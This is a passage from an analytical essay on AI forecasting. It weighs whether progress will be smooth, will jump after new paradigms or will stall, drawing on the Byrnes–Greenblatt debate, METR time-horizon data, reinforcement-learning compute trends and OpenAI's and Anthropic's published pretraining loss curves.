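The scenario is so abrupt because of his guess about compute. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to run a human-level system of this kind, and even to train it from scratch. More cautiously, he says it would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, so the new method would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s, a widely available type of data-centre chip, could do this in a little over three weeks at full speed. A company with enough hardware to train GPT-4 could immediately scale the method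 up a thousandfold, which is equivalent to about five years of compute growth at fourfold a year.

Byrnes also thinks research effort would hardly slow progress. He estimates that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, while *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years covering the same gap. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two years, and perhaps only a single training run. AI wouldn't need to improve itself first, though self-improvement could make the step even faster.

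The estimate depends on Byrnes's claim that reaching the level of a skilled human would be the hard part for his system, and that going far beyond it would take little extra work. The system would have to build its understanding almost from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, so they acquire many human abilities early and may then struggle to go beyond them. Until Byrnes's system could do things that language models can't, few people would notice or fund it, and it might become superintelligent before it reached the public. Byrnes thinks this will probably happen 5 to 25 years from now, though he stresses that nobody knows.

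### Would anything slow it down?

Greenblatt replies that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. A 30-page guide could convey much of how modern language models work, but researchers took many years to get from the basic idea to current systems.

Greenblatt also challenges the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and some became nearly as good as the best people with the help of human games and rules. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, is more favourable to Byrnes's case. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best, using less than three times as much compute by hour 40 as it had by hour 15. Greenblatt warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly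 superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute, with the system properly adjusted at each scale.

If new hardware were the only source, this much compute would take about two and a half to four years to add at fourfold growth a year. But it is about as much as the overhang in the invented example, where the developer supplied a hundredfold increase in six months. Greenblatt acknowledges that progress could be faster if data centres built for language models were available. His figures therefore make a jump within a week look unlikely, but they are compatible with a very fast year.

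Byrnes challenges people who expect smooth progress to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things clearly on the way to AGI, yet keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what this would be. Greenblatt suggests efficiency. The first version to match top experts might use a thousand times more compute than a human brain, and researchers would need time to close that gap. He therefore expects that, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

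This answer works only if somebody runs the inefficient version at large scale. A company has little reason to do that while the method still looks worse than its language models, which brings the dispute back to Yudkowsky's point about investment. Greenblatt's partial answer is that developers could combine an early version of the new method with language models, or train it on large amounts of human data, to get useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks that learning by imitation would probably hinder his kind of system. He adds that a mixed system that did no better than language models wouldn't count against his estimate, which starts when the new method can do impressive things that language models can't.

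Another commenter questioned whether the core would be a single discovery. Evolution works by small changes, most of which have to be useful on their own. The brain's algorithm might therefore consist of, say, 20 innovations, each hard to discover and making the system somewhat smarter. A few of them might be enough for a weak or very expensive AGI, and finding the rest would take time.

A third participant replied that people might not rediscover the parts in the same order. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from simpler machines that worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. So gradual evolution could still lead to a sudden invention. This seems less likely if researchers test each new component on its own or add it to an existing AI, as AI companies would have good reason to do.

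### How much weight the scenarios deserve

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance to a jump of at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to one at any point before extremely advanced superintelligence. He equates two years of progress with a roughly 400-fold increase in effective compute. At equal returns, the hypothetical hundredfold overhang would equal about a year and a half of progress, a little short of his two-year threshold.

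His confidence in continuity doesn't depend mainly on language models. He puts about a 65% chance on language models being the key paradigm behind AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035. But he expects compute to drive progress under other paradigms too, so developers would first reach each new ability on large clusters. He also thinks past rates of improvement in machine learning are some evidence about future methods, and that poor versions of a technology generally come before good ones.

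Byrnes rejects most of this. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the story of a long tail of algorithmic improvements to language models is somewhat misleading, and that whatever truth it has comes from the models' reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. Greenblatt's evidence is good for methods that resemble today's machine learning. Its main limitation is that it can't rule out a method that needs far less data and compute, and the argument for such a method rests on the example of the brain.

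The two also use "continuous" differently. Byrnes was baffled by the idea that the move from MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system that learned games through reinforcement learning, to language models was continuous. Greenblatt sees both as part of one machine-learning paradigm and thinks developers could move between them by gradual steps. Even if a gradual route exists, developers may not take it, or may move along it quickly.

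In another online discussion, an unnamed commenter gave maybe a 10% chance to a big algorithmic breakthrough that leads, over about a month, to very powerful AI from a starting point well below it. They gave perhaps 40%, with a lot of uncertainty, to very powerful AI emerging when a new paradigm or algorithm less than a year old had made progress substantially faster for a short period. The first possibility is a jump, but the second could be only a change in the rate of progress. On these estimates, a recent discovery is quite likely to contribute to very powerful AI, but a sudden jump in capability is not.

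The same commenter called reasoning models "very continuous", even though they were arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half. OpenAI had some prototype of the method by November 2023, about ten months before it released o1-preview. Companies usually test new methods at small scale first, which smooths progress, but they do their largest training runs only occasionally, which can make progress more uneven. Outsiders can therefore see a jump where people inside the company saw months of gradual improvement.

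## The case that needing new paradigms brings stalls rather than jumps

If AI progress depends on a few discoveries, there will be long periods without one. Several writers accept that language models need new paradigms and conclude that progress will mainly slow down. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, describes a slower scenario in which scaling up data and model size yields diminishing returns and reasoning models improve only at well-defined problems with clear answers. Further progress requires breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models or the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which happen only once every few years. Investors may pull back for a while. By 2035 in this scenario, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it hasn't fundamentally changed the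 world.

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis similarly expected that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI, and guessed that finding the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work.

### How long a wait to expect

The simplest model assumes that new paradigms arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that the chance of one arriving next month doesn't depend on when the last one came. The chance of a gap longer than t years is then

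P(gap > t) = e^(−rt)

To see why, we can split the t years into n short intervals. Each has a chance of about rt ÷ n of containing a discovery, so the chance that none contains one is (1 − rt ÷ n)^n, which approaches e^(−rt) as n grows.

If a paradigm arrives every two years on average, r is 0.5 and a gap has a 14% chance of lasting more than four years. If one arrives every five years, the chance is 45%. A decade usually contains several gaps, so the chance that it includes some four-year stretch without a discovery is higher, about 51% at the faster rate and 89% at the slower one. Random arrivals also produce clusters. At the faster rate, 22% of discoveries come within six months of the one before.

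In this model, the expected remaining wait is still two years after three years without a discovery, so a long wait doesn't mean that one is due. The real rate of discovery could change over time, since a growing field should raise it and running out of easy ideas should lower it.

Nobody has a good estimate of r. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* counts one major breakthrough, RL on written reasoning, in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. That suggests one every two years, but with only one event, a standard 95% interval runs from about one every 80 years to nearly three a year. The post's two examples suggest a slower rate, since researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI released o1-preview seven years later. If paradigms arrive every two years on average, a gap of seven years or more has only a 3% chance, compared with 25%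 if they arrive every five. The estimate also depends on whether we count advances in between, such as the discovery that pretraining improves predictably with scale.

The post argues that AGI within three or four years would need at least one such breakthrough a year. If AGI requires three more breakthroughs and one arrives every two years on average, the chance of getting all three within four years is 32%. So even at that optimistic rate, AGI would probably take more than four years, unless AI speeds up the search.

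### Why a handoff can happen without a jump

In the discussion under *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis guessed that new methods usually don't bring most of their value at once, so a long wait for one wouldn't usually end in a jump. New approaches tend to look promising in theory but work badly at first. People tinker with prototypes, and the new approach becomes commercially viable as soon as it is slightly better than the best existing technology, so performance improves continuously even though the design changes abruptly.

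A commenter went through Ruthenis's examples and thought, like Christiano, that cars overtook horses gradually. Refrigerators followed a trade that shipped ice from Maine, and early ones contaminated ice with ammonia. Only rockets seemed to the commenter like a real discontinuity. The commenter also found that when transformers replaced LSTMs, an older type of neural network, the rate at which the best models' loss fell changed by less than a factor of two.

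A crossover like this makes the jump smaller, but it can also lengthen the stall before it. Suppose the old method has stalled at a score of 100, and a newly discovered one scores 80 and gains 20 points a year. Outsiders see no progress while researchers look for the new method, or during the year it then takes to catch up.

Reasoning models only partly fit this account. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. o1 did far better on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics without much more training compute, so the new method was already well ahead on these tests when the public first saw it. But it had improved gradually before then. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025) discusses an OpenAI chart on which the first version of o1, trained with about a ten-thousandth of the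 compute used for o3, scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. The crossover argument therefore probably describes companies' internal progress better than their public releases.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-off ramp

The stall view treats the rapid progress since o1 as a burst from compute overhang, which would end once RL caught up with pretraining.

There are signs of an earlier, small stall. One commenter noted that METR's time horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and at that pace they would have reached 20 minutes.

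Epoch AI estimated how long RL compute could keep growing so quickly. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times the compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. DeepSeek used an estimated 6 × 10^23 operations for the RL stage of R1, which had similar benchmark scores to o1. That stage cost about $1 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of pretraining. The largest training runs were using more than 10^26 operations, about 170 times as much as R1's RL stage. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months, and Epoch AI expected it to converge with the frontier of total training compute by 2026.

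After that, only the fourfold yearly growth in total training compute would remain. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's charts suggested that scores rise by a roughly steady amount with each tenfold increase in compute, at least in mathematics and coding. Growing tenfold every four months gives three such increases a year, while growing fourfold a year gives 0.6 of one, so if compute were the only source of gains, progress would slow to about a fifth of its earlier pace. Epoch AI warned that developers might run short of suitable problems before then, and that RL might not carry over to fuzzier work. It also acknowledged that better data and algorithms could have produced most of the gains, in which case progress might stay fast.

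Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives a reason to expect a lower ceiling. It cites an experiment that tested models before and after RL, allowing up to several hundred attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, and more training hardly changed that point. This suggests RL mostly made the models more likely to give good answers they could already produce. However, the experiment covered only 150 to 450 training steps, and Microsoft AI has since described steady gains over many thousands.

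In 2025, Nesov also estimated that if the acceleration from the RL ramp stopped soon, it would have caused a one-time shift of less than a year in the long-run trend in time horizons. RL had by then almost caught up with pretraining for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. A forecaster writing in early 2026 put the gain higher. Horizons had been doubling every three and a half months, twice as fast as before 2024, and two years at that pace would leave models about two years ahead of the old trend. The forecaster expected growth to slow in 2026 and return to the old pace in 2027.

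RL compute probably caught up at about the time Epoch AI expected, though companies publish too little to date it exactly. The expected slowdown hasn't appeared yet. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, but early in the year Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Doubling every seven months from GPT-4's 5 minutes would have given only 2 hours 40 minutes by then, so Opus 4.6 was about 15 months ahead of that trend. The lead is larger than Nesov's estimate but smaller than the two years in the early-2026 forecast. The 15-month figure is rough because METR had few very long tasks and guessed the human completion times for some of them.

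METR updated its measurements in November and reported that AI capabilities relevant to research and development (R&D) are improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend also seems fairly robust to changes in METR's method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), treating human completion times differently never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, although the horizons themselves changed much more.

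The strongest evidence against a slowdown comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its conclusion that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) That earlier period includes much of the scale-up of reinforcement learning, so progress appears to have sped up again when forecasters expected it to slow. Outsiders can't fully check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz adds that public models alone could suggest one step up, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, which would not be a slowdown either.

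The forecasters may have been right about the ramp but wrong about overall progress, because other sources of gains took over. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, and pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026. The test isn't finished, though, since a commenter on *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* expected the new trend to become visible only in 2026 and 2027.

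### How the bear case has fared

Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that this pattern would continue through GPT-6. The first part was arguably right when measured by time horizon, which rose about sevenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (30 to 40 minutes) and about fourfold from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes). But the sevenfold gain took almost two years and the fourfold gain about six months. Ruthenis was also thinking of ever larger pretraining runs, whereas GPT-5 relied heavily on RL.

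Ruthenis's forecasts about mathematics have done worse. Ruthenis expected that longer written reasoning wouldn't solve maths, and doubted that it would bring paradigm shifts even in fields where answers are easy to check. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' computer-checked proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves that implies two other central conjectures in analysis. Ruthenis had also predicted that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would be misleading or cherry-picked, which doesn't plausibly describe such a proof. Ruthenis did allow for being wrong about maths, and warned that solved maths might invalidate the other predictions.

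Ruthenis's claim that language models were still as bad at staying on target through long tasks as in the days of GPT-3.5 also looks wrong, given a horizon of 12 hours. But the complaint that METR's test environments were unrealistically clean still has some force. METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

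The prediction that has held up best is that RL wouldn't carry over well to domains where results are hard to verify. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

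*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with the companies' data on real work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which suggests that AI is not only behind on real work but also improving more slowly there than on benchmarks. If it were only behind, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months.

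All of this is compatible with AI speeding up its own development, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that it already does, by a factor of about two. But a speedup of that size doesn't clearly refute the stall view, because the slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* also has AI doubling the pace of the researchers who look for breakthroughs, while people still have to supply the new concepts.

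### How a stall can set up a jump

Ruthenis expects a stall and then a jump. On this view, somebody will find a different approach to AI at some unknown point, probably in the 2030s, and by default everyone will die within a year. The commenter who discussed cars and refrigerators objected that this would require roughly as much progress in that year as in all the years before it, perhaps an eightfold rise in the rate. The commenter thought it more likely that a new design would appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029, and then make AI improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

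The size of a jump after a stall depends partly on how much compute overhang builds up during the wait, which depends on spending. Nesov estimates that the compute of the largest training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year, from roughly 24,000 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. Cheaper computing accounts for about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending for the rest. On this trend, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks companies probably couldn't afford without a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped growing after 2028, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

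A four-year stall would leave developers with about 159 times as much hardware if spending kept growing, but only 3.8 times as much if it stayed flat. At the earlier rate of elevenfold growth in effective compute a year, the first increase equals about 2.1 years of progress and the second about half a year. Investors don't seem to be losing interest yet. The Associated Press put the base size of Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 at about $81 billion, more than half the price of Nesov's 2028 system. If a stall began soon, developers could therefore have a lot of additional hardware when the next method arrived.

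After a stall, the switch to a new paradigm could look like a jump and still leave AI behind the old trend. Imagine an index that rose 10 points a year before a four-year stall and 1 point a year during it. A new method then puts 159 times as much hardware to use within a year, adding 21 points. At the stall's pace, that gain would have taken 21 years, so it comes 20 years early, enough to count as a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. But the index has risen only 25 points in five years, when the old trend would have added 50, so it is still two and a half years behind. The jump would badly surprise people who had planned around the stall, while those who had kept extrapolating the old trend would have expected more progress by then.

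A stall in spending could also delay the next discovery. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that emerge only at new scales of compute. If so, slower hardware growth would also lower r, so the next discovery would take longer to arrive while less overhang built up. Davidson notes, as evidence against this, that METR foresaw no bottlenecks at Anthropic.

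A slowdown in compute growth would probably take time to affect AI's abilities. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until about 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make good use of the hardware they already have. That would give researchers two or three years to find a new paradigm before outsiders noticed a stall. If new paradigms arrive every two years on average, the chance of finding one within two and a half years is about 71%.

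## Whether pretraining returns have run out

The worry that AI progress will jump and the worry that it will stall both rest in large part on the premise that more pretraining no longer brings worthwhile gains. By the end of 2024 this was close to the common view in the field. The evidence for it was real but mostly indirect. For another two years, the companies kept private the loss figures that could have settled the question.

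### Why people believed it

Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept releasing small and medium-sized models that matched their older large ones, but nobody had released a much larger model that was dramatically better. Google's biggest model was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced a year before. Anthropic had promised a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of 2024, then removed the date from its website.

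Bloomberg and The Information reported that recent large training runs had disappointed all three companies. The Information wrote that OpenAI's Orion beat earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the reports, writing that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee thought both accounts could be true. Anthropic charged five times as much for its previous Opus model's output as for Sonnet's, which was a good reason to sell the smaller model. But OpenAI had just started selling a $200-a-month subscription that included its best reasoning model, so some customers would evidently pay for a big improvement. Lee inferred that neither Orion nor the new Opus was a big improvement.

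In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, told a machine-learning conference that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end" because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. A year earlier he had called the data situation "still quite good".

OpenAI released Orion two months later as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model up to then and cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that it scored 37% on the AIME, a mathematics contest, while o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model, scored 87%. GPT-4.5 knew more facts and many people liked its writing, but it was hard to justify at that price, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within five months.

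This could mean that loss had stopped falling as developers added compute, that loss was still falling but models weren't becoming much more useful, or that the same money bought larger improvements elsewhere. The last explanation probably fits the 2024 evidence best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and was on hold until reasoning caught up to log-linear returns. Returns to pretraining had been log-linear for years, while reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks was new and still had easy gains left. On McGrew's account, developers would return to pretraining once those gains were gone.

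### The loss curves

In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models as they stand after pretraining) back to GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% (a geometric average over the test text), GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the mathematics model 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%.

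These figures leave out a long flat stretch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Loss improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge leap by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model was better still. So the people who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were roughly right about the models OpenAI was releasing.

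GPT-4.5 is the exception. Its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. GPT-4.5 did more than any other model to persuade people that scaling had failed, even though it was a much better predictor than the models before it. OpenAI then went back to building on weaker, cheaper base models, so part of the flat stretch reflects what OpenAI chose to release.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the bend in the log-perplexity trend to February 2026. In their two-segment fit, log-perplexity falls by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Nine months at the new rate lower it by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By the years-early measure, that is a lead of about 4.6 years over the old trend, built up across several releases.

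The lead looks so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. The slow segment is also a poor picture of steady progress. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by roughly 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and early 2026, depending on where in 2022 the line starts, which is about the same as the 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. OpenAI's record looks more like an early drop, a plateau with GPT-4.5 below it, and a second, longer drop.

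Kaplan answered on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. METR updated its analysis to include it, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarises the comparison. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test texts, so the shapes of their curves can be compared, at least loosely, but not the levels. If a shortage of text had been holding everyone back, as Sutskever's argument suggests, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too.

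### How far the test can mislead

OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected that recent models train with more focus on code, so their loss on code could fall much faster than their loss on anything else. Mowshowitz thinks the shape of the graph could be an artefact but doubts it, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. The graph could also mislead if OpenAI's own models wrote some of that code, because later models with similar training might predict it unusually well.

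Results from the startup Magic suggest that measured gains in pretraining efficiency can depend heavily on the text used to measure them. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports how much less compute Magic's newest recipe needs to reach the same loss as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model. It needs 48 times less on private code, 21 times less on new mathematics papers, and 127 times less on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Someone who saw only one of these figures could misjudge the others by as much as a factor of six.

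Another problem is that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new scheme splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. A real improvement of 5% would then look like no improvement. This could have made the plateau look flatter than it was, though it wouldn't explain a later drop among models that share the newer scheme.

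METR's analysis also dates models by their release, which can come many months after pretraining. If OpenAI cut that delay from twelve months to six during 2026, nine months of releases would contain fifteen months of training progress, and the slope would look 1.7 times as steep as it should. That is still far less than a factor of seven.

The record also contains only 13 models, and the steep part covers less than a year. METR left the internal model out of its fit. According to Techkoll, loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, depending on how the analyst draws the lines. I am more confident that the bend exists than I am about its size.

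### Why loss began to fall faster

Better algorithms are the most obvious candidate. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, which it credits to the combined effect of tens of changes to architecture, training procedure, objective and data. Its progress was uneven. Its recipe became 1.9 times more efficient between late 2024 and early 2026. The July 2026 version was 11 times more efficient again, and the September version a further 24 times. If something like this happened at OpenAI, its newer models should reach a lower loss than its older ones with the same compute, on most kinds of text.

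Better data would produce more uneven gains, with the largest in the subjects developers had worked on hardest, such as code. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attributed more of the efficiency gains in small models to data than to changes in the models themselves.

AI help with research should produce a continuing acceleration, because each generation of models would be a better assistant than the last. METR's case that this is already happening at Anthropic relies partly on redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. AI help explains the start of the bend less well than its later part, because a model released in February 2026, after three or four months of training, used a recipe that researchers had settled by about October 2025 with help from much weaker AI.

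The fourth explanation doesn't require a new source of progress. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI applied all of that ordinary human research together, then used a compute overhang to scale up in several quick, possibly overlapping steps. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another of the largest runs. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

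A rough calculation suggests that gw's backlog may be just large enough to explain the fall in loss. At the earlier estimate of about 11.2-fold growth in effective compute a year, two missed years come to about 125 times as much. In Magic's runs, going from about 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^23 operations cut loss on private code by 9%, and the next tenfold increase cut it by 4%. At those rates, a 125-fold increase would cut loss by between 8% and 16%, taking a model from 0.91 to somewhere between 0.84 and 0.77. OpenAI got to about 0.76. So the backlog could explain most of the fall if returns were at the better end of that range, but if they were at the worse end, something else contributed about half.

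Magic's history resembles gw's story in one respect. Its early attempts at large runs "kept blowing up", and it had to build a stable foundation and find bugs before its other improvements could help. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect something similar after a deliberate pause, because a company that held back its training runs would keep collecting unused methods and could then catch up very quickly.

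The Anthropic curve gives gw's hypothesis some support. Anthropic's loss never went flat, so the company had less to catch up on, and the bend in its curve is less clear. But its loss does seem to have started falling faster, and OpenAI's failed runs can't have caused that. I think the most likely explanation is a large one-off catch-up at OpenAI on top of a smaller acceleration shared by more than one company.

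METR can't separate the explanations without data that OpenAI hasn't published. Each model's training compute would be the most useful, and Raschka has asked for the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. If old and new models lie on one curve, the bend came from scaling up. If the new models lie below the old curve, better algorithms or data contributed, and OpenAI could tell which by training with an old recipe on new data and with a new recipe on old data. METR would also need training start dates, a list of failed runs, and loss on text other than code.

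Even without any of that, time will help show which explanation is right. The slope should ease once the backlog is gone if OpenAI was catching up, but not if its researchers have found a lasting way to go faster. OpenAI says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the current rate, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

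### How much progress comes from elsewhere

Lower loss matters for the continuity question only if it makes models more capable. Magic's work suggests that it does, and that small reductions in loss can bring large gains in capability. Its largest base model had 4% lower loss on code and 9% lower loss on worked mathematics than a model trained with a tenth of the compute. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the larger model solved 72% of a private set of competition problems and the smaller one solved 31%.

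But models can also become much more capable with little change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly raised capability but barely changed loss.

The opposite happened in 2026. Loss at OpenAI fell much faster, yet neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that point. (The speed-up at Anthropic doesn't match either, since EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) dates it to months before OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.) In an early research note of 5 December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis for why the indices show no break. Models differ in how well they use additional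 output, such as long written reasoning, and the indices let them use a lot of it. The balance between this skill and raw prediction has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

If it is right, the steady rise in ECI came from two unsteady sources, one of which sped up while the other slowed. These changes could have offset each other by chance, or because of how developers allocate compute. They move it towards whichever method gives the largest gains, and unused ideas for the other method build up until developers return to it. That would smooth overall progress for as long as there is a second method to turn to.

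Ivanov's estimate of how much progress comes from outside pretraining rests on 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and on a simple equation:

ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly gain for models whose underlying predictors are equally good. It is 6.9 points a year, with an interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The open-weight frontier rose 13.3 points a year, and dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% mentioned earlier. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov also measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, and the choice of text made little difference, which is evidence against Ord's worry, at least for open-weight models.

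If the estimate carried over to the leading companies and pretraining stopped improving, progress would continue at about half its current speed. A ten-point gain in ECI would take about 17 months instead of nine. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

The 52% is an average over an unusual period, though. Release date is a proxy for everything else that improved over those 18 months, including the rapid growth of reinforcement learning compute, which can't continue at that pace. It could also include any gains open-weight developers made by training on the output of stronger closed models. The share also varies over time. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in about eleven months at nearly constant loss, faster than the whole frontier's trend of 16.6 points a year,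 so for a while nearly all of its progress came from outside pretraining.

### What this does to the shared premise

Pretraining progress at OpenAI plateaued for almost three years and then sped up sharply. This is a problem for the jump view, which ties sudden change to new paradigms. The sharpest acceleration in the public record of pretraining happened within the old paradigm, and if gw is right, it came from fixing a fault, which took OpenAI two years, rather than from a major discovery.

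The stall view is more plausible in one respect. If reinforcement learning had not arrived in 2024, OpenAI's capabilities might well have stalled for a long time, since its base models were barely improving. Anthropic's loss was still falling, so the field as a whole would have slowed less.

The episode also suggests that a long wait is less likely. The earlier figure of a 45% chance that a gap lasts more than four years counted only new paradigms, arriving every five years on average. If old paradigms also restart about once every five years, the chance falls to 20%. That restart rate is based on a single case, and the two kinds of event may not be independent, because compute used for a new method isn't available to revive an old one. Even so, anyone forecasting a stall now has to explain why several methods would be exhausted at the same time and why none would recover.

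## Whether large research fields smooth out discovery

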